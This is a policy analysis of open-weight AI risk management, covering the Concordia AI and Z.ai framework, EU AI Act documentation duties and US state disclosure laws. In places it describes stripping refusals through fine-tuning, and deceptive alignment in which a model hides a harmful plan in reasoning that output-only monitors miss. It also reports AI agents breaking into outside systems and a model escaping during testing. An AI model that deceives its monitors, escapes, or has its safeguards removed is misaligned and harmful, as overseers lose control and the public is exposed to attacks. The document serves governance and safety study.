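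The lack of attributed attacks counts strongly against one prediction, that releasing a model this capable would quickly cripple essential services. People would have noticed such a disaster even without knowing which model was responsible. Lambert cites the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. By December, no disaster on that scale had been publicly linked to a comparable open model.

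The same lack of evidence is a much weaker reason to rule out smaller harms. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators publicly trace one in ten severe attacks to the model used. If criminals had carried out five severe attacks with GLM-5.3, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that investigators had publicly traced none of them to the model. If investigators could trace eight in ten, that chance would be about 0.03%. The actual rate is unknown, but it is probably low for a model that attackers can run on their own machines.

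Misuse of closed models leaves more evidence because their developers can search their own logs. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals and spies misusing Claude. Saxe uses these accounts in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* to illustrate what attackers could do with a private model. Z.ai has no comparable logs for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. A count of known incidents would therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, even if criminals misused both equally often.

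Better evidence would have to come from the people who investigate attacks. They sometimes recover the attackers' tools or seize their servers, and could record which models they find. Hosting services could also report misuse of the open models they run. Neither source would give a complete count, but both would be more informative than reports from a developer, which cannot see the attacks.

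## A risk framework for open weights from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, about three months after releasing the open-weight model GLM-5.3, Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide to managing the risks of such releases. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the best available, so it does not apply to a hobbyist's merge of two small models.

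The guide adapts the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2026 for advanced models in general. Many of that framework's measures work only if the developer can control access, monitor use and withdraw a model. Concordia AI and Z.ai identify these measures, explain why they fail once anyone can download the weights, and propose replacements. Their approach implies that developers of open and closed models should have different duties, including different things to disclose.

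### Six stages

The guide keeps the parent framework's six stages. In the first, risk identification, a developer lists what could go wrong. For open weights, the list includes users running the model without labelling its output as AI-generated, and flaws in a popular base model causing failures in many products at once.

The developer then sets thresholds, with red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning. In risk analysis, the developer tests whether a model has crossed a line. This analysis begins before training, because nobody can revise choices about data and model size after release. In risk evaluation, the developer uses the results to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines how the model may be released. The last two stages are mitigation, which covers safeguards, and governance, which covers responsibility and disclosure.

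### Replacing the controls a developer loses

The replacements are spread over several stages. Four of them show the method.

| Measure in the parent framework | Why it fails after release | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users, and filters on requests and answers | People run the model on their own machines | Filter the training data, make refusals harder to remove, and have platforms check who downloads the model |
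| Monitoring of use | The developer has no logs | Study abuse of similar closed models, watch public derivatives and share warnings |
| Rolling back a release | Existing copies keep working | Widen access in stages and release the weights last |
| Risk committees and review boards at the developer | They have no authority over people who adapt, host or deploy the model | Set up similar processes at those organisations |

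Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that most of the replacements are weaker than the originals. They write that indirect monitoring does "not close the visibility gap." Abuse of closed models is also an imperfect guide to abuse of open ones, because a careful criminal may choose an open model to avoid being watched.

Concordia AI and Z.ai also acknowledge the limits of safeguards in the weights. Fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge. An attacker who wants harmful examples for fine-tuning can get the safeguarded model to write them. Two newer ideas are to train dangerous skills into separate modules that the developer withholds, and to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. Researchers have shown the first only at small scale, and nobody has demonstrated the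 second on a frontier model.

The guide rates filtering training data more highly, calling it one of the most durable defences available. It cites three studies from 2025, including Deep Ignorance, and repeats the warning about information supplied in prompts, but leaves out the later doubts raised by Rosati and colleagues. A developer who relied on the guide alone would probably trust filtering too much.

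### Four factors and a wider margin of safety

Concordia AI and Z.ai use four factors to judge when a model has become too dangerous:

- **Deployment environment** is where people use the model, for what, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including criminals, careless operators and the model's own unexpected behaviour.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do, without extra safeguards, that would make the harm possible.
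- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because companies patch software quickly or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three factors come from the 2025 version of the parent framework. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used them to assess models in seven risk areas, including hacking and biological and chemical dangers. In the open-weight guide, a model crosses the threshold when the three together exceed what society can absorb.

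Releasing the weights makes the first three factors worse. The deployment environment can be any computer, with or without oversight. The relevant capability is what worst-case testing measures. The threat comes from four groups at once: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single computing node, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. These groups also help one another. For example, once a professional team removes the refusals and uploads the modified model, ordinary users can download it without any special skill. The guide therefore recommends a wider safety margin, so that an open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one.

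In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks and tests it on 100 simulated attacks. The model completes 5 with its safeguards in place and 40 after hostile fine-tuning.

| Factor | Released as a closed service | Released as open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | One service, with logs, filters and account bans | Any computer, with no common oversight |
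| Threat source | Customers who pass identity checks, a few of whom try jailbreaks | All four groups, including people using copies without refusals |
| Enabling capability | 5 attacks, or more if a jailbreak works | 40 attacks |
| Societal resilience | Hospitals can get access before other customers | Hospitals can run the model themselves, but attackers get it on the same day |

The closed version might be tolerable with strict identity checks and monitoring. The open version probably isn't, at least until hospitals have used the model to find and fix their weaknesses, after which the same weights might be safe enough to release.

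This example needed invented numbers because the guide has no numerical thresholds. For the red lines, it refers readers to four tables in the parent framework. It does not specify how much lower an open model's limit should be than a closed model's, and it calls for a "holistic judgment" of all four factors instead of a separate test for each. Two careful companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The guide allows for such differences because some companies tolerate more risk than others. The problem is common among voluntary frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' frameworks also differ in how they define thresholds and how large a buffer they leave between test results and those thresholds.

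A developer would also have to specify which test score it compares with the limit. Suppose the limit in the hospital example is 20 attacks for a closed model and 10 for an open one. The open model passes if the developer uses the safeguarded version's score of 5, but fails if it uses the score of 40. The guide calls for worst-case testing, so the developer should use the 40. A lower limit can still make sense to allow for better attacks discovered later, but the developer would need to compare it with the worst-case score.

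Resilience is also hard to apply because the guide refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but anyone in the world can download open weights. A release reaches countries with good hospital security and countries without it at the same time.

### From zones to a release decision

A model falls in the green zone and qualifies for full open release only if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone fine-tunes the model for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first or by offering the model through its own service while it evaluates the weights. A model in the red zone stays unreleased until the developer has re-evaluated it. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, other organisations have to limit the damage.

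The green-zone test is demanding, and it is hard to see how GLM-5.3 would have passed it. The guide doesn't assign the model to a zone, but presents it as an example of staged release, even though anyone could download the weights after two weeks. It also doesn't explain what a developer must learn in one stage before moving to the next. The guide says that Z.ai finished the safety evaluation before publishing the weights, but its source is a post the company made on X on 14 August, before the weights were published.

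The guide also bases the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that surpass them need the most intensive testing and a third-party audit. Those that equal them need standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and those well below them need only simplified evaluation. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by several months, so the strictest requirements would rarely apply.

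Closed models are a poor baseline if few people can use them. An open model that only matched the restricted Mythos Preview would make the same ability available to everyone, yet this scheme would not require an audit.

### What the model card should disclose

Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to publish detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. Their examples of good practice include Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier released with a technical report and benchmarks, and DeepSeek's R1 paper, which it submitted to peer review at *Nature*. They also want estimates of remaining risk to reflect the greater uncertainty about open models, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last.

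Developers should repeat the relevant tests when they materially change the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. If a company releases the weights of a model that it previously offered only as a service, the old safety results may no longer apply, even though the model itself is unchanged.

The most specific request concerns reasoning. Many recent models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer or act. A model could form a harmful plan in those steps while its visible answers remain harmless, a possibility that researchers call deceptive alignment. The guide therefore asks model and system cards to disclose three things:

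1. whether extended reasoning is switched on;
2. whether a safety monitor reads the whole chain of reasoning or only the final output;
3. which risks the monitoring does not address.

This would be useful to a company that lets a model manage its files, because a monitor that checks only final answers could miss a plan that develops over hundreds of steps. Chae and colleagues' proposed safety card focuses on a model's ancestry and refusals, so this request would fill a gap there.

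But the second question suits a closed service better than downloaded weights. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to monitor it, and someone planning a crime won't. A good model card would warn users that the download contains no monitor, describe the monitor the developer used in testing, and report how often it missed bad behaviour. Honest users could then build their own monitors, with the advantage of seeing all the reasoning the model writes out.

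### Hosting platforms as overseers

Because the developer no longer controls access, the guide relies on platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. It describes them as the places where "oversight actually happens", because researchers and auditors go there to find model cards and download models. Under the guide, platforms and the companies that deploy models would also take over identity checks and monitoring of use. The guide doesn't specify what a card must contain before a platform accepts a model, or who would pay for the checks.

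Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, had already described what such a review might involve. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which the group later expanded to cover hosting services, suggests that platforms check whether the documentation is complete and clear, whether the advice to downstream developers is adequate, and whether the developer has tested the model properly. Platforms could do this when someone reports a model or, for some models, before allowing an upload. They would publish their criteria.

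The guidance also describes the drawbacks of reviewing models in advance. Developers often upload new versions, and a review before each one would slow them down. A platform that approves models in advance might also come to look like a publisher instead of a neutral host. And a reviewer who reads only the documentation can notice that a safety test is missing, but can't tell whether reported results are false.

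How much a platform can monitor depends on the services it offers. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), written after a workshop with GitHub, points out that a service on which people can run models has powers similar to an application developer's, including monitoring. A platform that only distributes files can record who downloaded a model, but it can't monitor what they do with it afterwards.

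Identity checks have a similar weakness, since one approved person can upload a copy elsewhere, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed. A platform could recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but compressing the model or training it further changes the fingerprint. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people re-upload derivatives. Platforms can still help honest users by displaying the original model's warnings on the pages of known derivatives and making stripped models harder to find.

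### A voluntary guide with an interested author

The guide is voluntary, and no outside body checks whether developers follow it. It does not commit Z.ai to applying the recommendations to its own next model. Searches in early December 2026 found no outside assessment of the guide.

Three of the eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in rules that permit open release. That interest may help explain the guide's generous account of GLM-5.3 and its light treatment of models that only match the frontier. But some of the guide's recommendations are inconvenient for Z.ai. It describes worst-case testing as a necessary step before open release, and outsiders can now hold the company to that standard. Z.ai published no such results for GLM-5.3.

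The framework's most questionable choice is to leave out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Concordia AI and Z.ai justify this by noting that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes the danger worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This is partly right, because a model's tendency to deceive people doesn't depend on who can download it, and open weights help researchers look for such tendencies. But the guide itself explains that developers of open models can't monitor or withdraw them, which is how a company would respond if a released model began to misbehave. The omission also fits badly with the rest of the guide, which adopts the parent framework's red lines on loss of control and asks for disclosures about deceptive reasoning. A developer following the guide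 would have to stop at a red line without any advice on how open release affects the risk.

### Different duties for open and closed models

Other organisations had already proposed different rules for different kinds of model and release. Partnership on AI offers separate checklists according to a model's abilities and how it is released. One covers advanced models with open weights, while two others cover frontier models under restricted release or in closed products. In the open-weights checklist, Partnership on AI suggests that open models should meet "a higher bar" in tests for abuse, because developers have fewer ways to intervene after release. The Concordia AI and Z.ai guide covers frontier models with open weights, which those three checklists leave out. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers, in which how open a model is depends on its demonstrated safety and the context of its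 release.

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, makes a similar distinction. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe it as the country's most influential AI standards body and find growing concern about abuse of open-source models in version 2.0 of its safety framework. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is not legally binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing out binding rules.

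TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists different safety weaknesses for open and closed models. Closed-model developers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust. With open models, people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. Concordia AI and Z.ai report that TC260 also wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. They attribute this advice to version 2.0 in their text but cite version 3.0 in their bibliography.

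TC260's contrast suggests that open and closed developers should fill in different documentation forms. A closed developer should explain its filters and rules, report how often it bans accounts, and record changes to the service. An open developer should report the results of hostile fine-tuning and list any guardrails that were used in its tests but aren't included in the download. If both fill in the same form, the open developer can answer questions about usage by stating that it has no data, as IBM did in the transparency index.

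Both kinds of developer should still disclose where their training data came from, which other models influenced theirs, and how their models, with refusals removed, score on tests of dangerous abilities.

Defenders of open release may object that "different" will mean "heavier" for open developers. For frontier models it will, because worst-case testing is expensive. Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, in which people cause harm through ignorance, from deliberate misuse. Product safety policies should also address reckless use, while deliberate misuse may call for public measures such as better biosecurity. This distinction helps keep the burden in proportion. Advice to downstream developers can prevent reckless use, and even a small open developer can afford to write it. Expensive tests for deliberate misuse make sense only for models that could give an attacker substantial new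 abilities.

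## The EU AI Act and its Model Documentation Form

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts many developers of open-weight models from some of the paperwork that developers of closed models have to prepare, but the exemption does not cover the most powerful models. The documentation requirements have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

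The Act's obligations for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it commercially in the EU under their own name. Providers can be based anywhere in the world, and offering a model as a free download counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that when a company uploads its model to an online repository, the company is the provider, not the repository's owner. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

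As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each training token. The Deep Ignorance models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so they probably fall outside the rules. The rules do cover a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

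### Who receives what

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* gives in their current wording:

1. They keep technical documentation that covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. National authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it.
2. They give downstream developers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
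3. They adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
4. They publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these providers have to evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

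Only the last of the four basic duties produces a document that the public is entitled to see. Its template covers public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. They also name the models that generated their synthetic data, which would reveal some of the hidden model ancestry that Chae and colleagues complained about.

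### Inside the form

To show that they comply, companies can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes the Model Documentation Form, which covers the first two duties in a single document and marks who should receive each item.

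| Type of item | Authorities, on request | Downstream developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, distribution and licence | yes | yes | no duty |
| Architecture, size, inputs and outputs | yes | yes | no duty |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | yes | yes | no duty |
| What others need to build the model into a product | yes | yes | no duty |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | yes | yes | partly, through the separate summary |
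| Amount of data, how the developer chose it, checks for bias and unsuitable sources | yes | no | partly, through the separate summary |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | yes | no | no duty |
| Computing and energy used | yes | no | no duty |

The form is much more specific than earlier rules. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements in government policies often lacked precision. But a developer can complete the form without publishing any of it. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing, and the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. Researchers, journalists and people who run the model at home have no right to read the completed form.

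This secrecy would be useful for details too sensitive to publish, such as the contents of a data filter, but the form covers few of them. A developer might describe a safety filter under data curation, but no item covers what the model can do once its refusals are removed or how much fine-tuning its safeguards can withstand. That information has to come from the evaluations under Article 55, which apply only to models with systemic risk.

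### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, so it doesn't have to fill in the form. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need to appoint a representative there. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary because, as the European Commission points out, releasing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it.

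The exemption has three conditions. First, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Second, the developer can't charge for this, whether in money, advertising or personal data, although it may sell optional support. Third, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including at least its inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations and the technical means for building it into a product. A developer that uploads its weights with an empty model card therefore doesn't qualify. In effect, an exempt developer must publish some of the information that other providers need only give to downstream developers.

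Three hypothetical models show how the rules work. The first has 8 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. The second is identical except that its licence, like Llama 2's, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. The third has 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens and an MIT licence.

| | Small model, Apache 2.0 | Small model, limit on users | Large model, MIT |
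|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Documentation for authorities | no | yes | yes |
| Information for downstream developers | no, but must publish usage information | yes | yes |
| Copyright policy and public training summary | yes | yes | yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | no | yes | yes |
| Article 55 safety duties | no | no | yes |

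The exemption was made for cases like a small model released under the Apache licence. Its developer writes a decent model card, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and doesn't have to send anything to the AI Office unless officials ask about those duties.

**The small model with a restricted licence** loses the exemption because of the limit on users. A ban on commercial use would have the same effect. However, the guidelines allow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't single out particular groups, so a ban on weapons development would probably be acceptable. Developers may also verify who downloads the model if they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. This could permit the identity checks that Concordia AI and Z.ai want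 from hosting platforms.

It is less clear whether the licence Chae and colleagues propose would qualify, because it includes all of Meta's Llama 4 use policy, and the Commission might not consider every ban in that policy proportionate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) similarly warns that extra contract terms for people who modify a model could put the exemption at risk. So developers have a reason to keep their use policies short. Shorter policies reduce safety only slightly, because use policies rarely stop anyone intent on misuse.

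Large models get no exemption, whatever their licence. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and so poses systemic risk. Publishing the weights doesn't make such a model less dangerous. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Since companies plan their computing in advance, this may be before training begins, when officials can still influence choices about data.

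A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough. The Commission treats safeguards as part of the response to the risk, so a model keeps its classification however well it refuses harmful requests. This is the right approach for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

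### Is 10²⁵ the right line?

Models that worry people can fall below the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of its R1 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Many leading open-weight models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which keeps their training compute low for their size.

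Distillation widens the gap because, under the guidelines, a developer that distils a large model into a smaller one doesn't have to count the computing used to train the large one. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability and still fall below the threshold.

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the safety duties then start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. By then, people may have been downloading an open-weight model for months. The duties can affect whether and how the developer releases such a model only if the Commission designates it before release.

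The category also shifts as models improve, because the guidelines define the most advanced models relative to others at the time and expect the required level to rise. A provider could therefore argue that a model that would have counted as exceptionally dangerous two years ago is now ordinary. A moving threshold makes sense for directing officials' limited attention, but, like marginal-risk analysis, it allows the accepted level of risk to keep rising.

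### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most people who modify a model take on no duties under these rules. According to the guidelines, a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

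For the small Apache model, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 5 trillion tokens of further training. A hospital group that fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of medical text uses 0.13% of the original compute and has no obligations as a model provider. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its changes and new training data. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company takes on the Article 55 duties.

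If a downstream developer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The limit for the Apache model would then fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. Exempt developers don't have to disclose their compute, and when they don't, downstream developers can face stricter duties.

A rule based on compute suits ordinary product development, but it misses the kind of modification that matters most for misuse. The main attack on the Deep Ignorance models used about 1/600 of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold, and removing refusals generally takes even less. None of the Llama 3.1 descendants described earlier would come close to the threshold either, because merging and compression need very little compute.

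The guidelines allow a smaller modification to count as a "significant change", because the one-third rule is only an indicator. Removing the refusals from a frontier model might qualify. But the European Commission says in its FAQ that developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold. Even if an anonymous uploader did count as a provider, they would be hard to penalise.

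The burden therefore returns to the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small modifications, and the removal of refusals is the most predictable of these. Read this way, the rules already give developers of powerful open models a reason to do worst-case testing.

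Companies that build products can also become providers without modifying a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the second company counts as the model's provider and would have to document training it took no part in.

### The safety chapter and open weights

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a general safety framework, then a report on each model covering its evaluations, remaining risks and safeguards. Safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and suit how the company releases the model. This is the most useful requirement in the Code for open-weight models, because refusals alone are unlikely to satisfy it.

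The reporting deadline is looser than it should be. A signatory must give the AI Office its model report by the time the model reaches the market, but it may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. For an open-weight model, the signatory should submit the full report before uploading the weights, while officials can still demand a fix that reaches every user.

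Three of the chapter's commitments depend heavily on how a company releases its model.

| Commitment | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Can analyse its own logs as well as outside reports | Relies on user feedback, public repositories, forums and outside research |
| Reporting serious incidents | May detect an incident itself | Usually learns of one from victims, police, journalists or downstream developers |
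| Protecting the weights from theft | Continues for as long as the company keeps the weights | Ends when anyone can download them |

The deadlines for incident reports range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so the developer of an open-weight model can meet the Code's deadline even if it reports an attack months after it happened. The European Commission also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the theft or escape of a model's weights, though weights cannot be stolen once the company has published them.

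Under the security commitment, even developers who plan to release their weights openly must protect them until release. If a thief published the weights early, the developer would lose the chance to finish its tests or cancel the release. But the Code waives the commitment for any model less capable than one that people can already download. A powerful open release can therefore exempt other companies' weaker closed models from the commitment.

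### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing is a poor guide to how much a company tells the public, since these companies' scores on the transparency index range from Mistral's 18 to IBM's 95. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

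The Act also binds companies that don't sign the Code of Practice. They have to demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. This is reassuring mainly about closed models, because many of the leading open-weight models come from China.

During the first year, the AI Office could only hold talks with companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and order a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, govern how companies give evaluators access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Officials can download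 the weights of an open-weight model, but they would still need the developer's help to see the training data.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. An open developer can answer the first three questions as fully as a closed one, but can say much less about monitoring.

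More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that many developers had published only thin training summaries or none, although the Act requires these summaries for both open and closed models. They are the only documents the Act guarantees to the public.

The safety requests were soon linked to the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office wrote to both companies because it found insufficient the documents they had volunteered. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Neither case involved open weights, but both show the advantage of a regulator that can ask follow-up questions, which readers of a model card can't do.

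The Office has limited staff for this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. It can also get information through new channels, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for complaints from the public, whistleblower reports, and complaints from downstream developers about missing documentation, copyright or security. However, a downstream developer who uses an exempt model can't complain that the provider never filled in the form.

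News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no fine or recall under these rules, but a Commission spokesman warned in September that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The threat is much weaker once a developer has released a model's weights, since a recall would not remove saved copies.

Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The Commission's consolidated text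 shows no change to the four documentation duties or the open-source exemption.

### Too lenient and too strict

One criticism of the exemption is that it excuses the developers whose documentation downstream users most need. A business that buys access to a closed model can demand information in its contract, but a small firm that downloads an open one has no contract and often nobody to ask, even though it may have its own duties under the Act. The best-known open developers also scored poorly on the transparency index.

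Under the Commission's guidelines, an exempt developer must still publish the model's capabilities and limitations. This helps, but the guidelines require only minimal information about usage. The developer can leave out how it curated its data, which the Model Documentation Form would require it to disclose to downstream developers.

Critics on the other side say that the remaining duties burden small open developers most. The 10²³ threshold is low enough to reach for roughly $140,000, assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and runs for about 69,000 hours at $2 an hour. A start-up with that budget has to track opt-outs across the websites it crawls and publish a list of sources that rights holders can use in lawsuits. Google has the same duties but has a large legal department to handle them. The Commission has reduced the burden by letting small companies list fewer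 domains and by setting the threshold high enough to exclude many academic models.

Both criticisms are largely right, because they concern different duties. The exemption removes the duty to give downstream developers information that is fairly easy to write and useful to honest users. It keeps the copyright duties, which are more burdensome and mainly serve rights holders. The EU could improve the balance by having exempt developers publish the half of the form meant for downstream developers, and by giving the smallest ones a simpler copyright procedure. That would help companies avoid choosing an unsuitable model. The Commission could do more to reduce deliberate misuse by identifying dangerous open models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP before their developers release them.

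## Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

California first tried to control how developers release their most powerful AI models. When that failed, it turned to disclosure, and New York and Illinois followed. The EU exempts many open models from some documentation requirements, but the three states' laws use the same wording for open and closed models. The laws still affect the two differently, mainly because developers can report only the incidents they hear about, and developers of open models may hear about fewer.

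### From shutdown to disclosure

California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" (AGORA, 2024). Developers of open models objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers.

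The final wording largely dealt with that objection. It limited the shutdown requirement to training and to copies "controlled by" the developer. The requirement to report incidents within 72 hours had a similar limit for derivative models.

Other duties still covered copies the developer did not control. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and it could not release a model that posed such a risk. It also had to explain how its tests assessed later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. For an open-weight model, this came close to a legal requirement for worst-case testing. Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative excluded fine-tunes that cost less than $10 million, and therefore almost every attempt to remove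 refusals. That was probably a drafting mistake, and the testing duty covered such fine-tunes anyway.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the group recommended prioritizing transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn this advice into law.

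SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and then do what they published. It has no shutdown requirement and doesn't ban risky releases. Each company chooses its own tests, so one that releases weights could comply after testing only the version with its refusals intact. Dropping the duty to test for modifications was a real loss for open-weight safety, and it wasn't necessary to resolve the dispute over shutdowns.

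SB 53 requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its frontier models, whoever runs the copy, and has no separate rule for copies outside the developer's control. As written, this reporting duty is broader than SB 1047's, but it applies only once the developer discovers the incident.

### One template in three states

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share a core template. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

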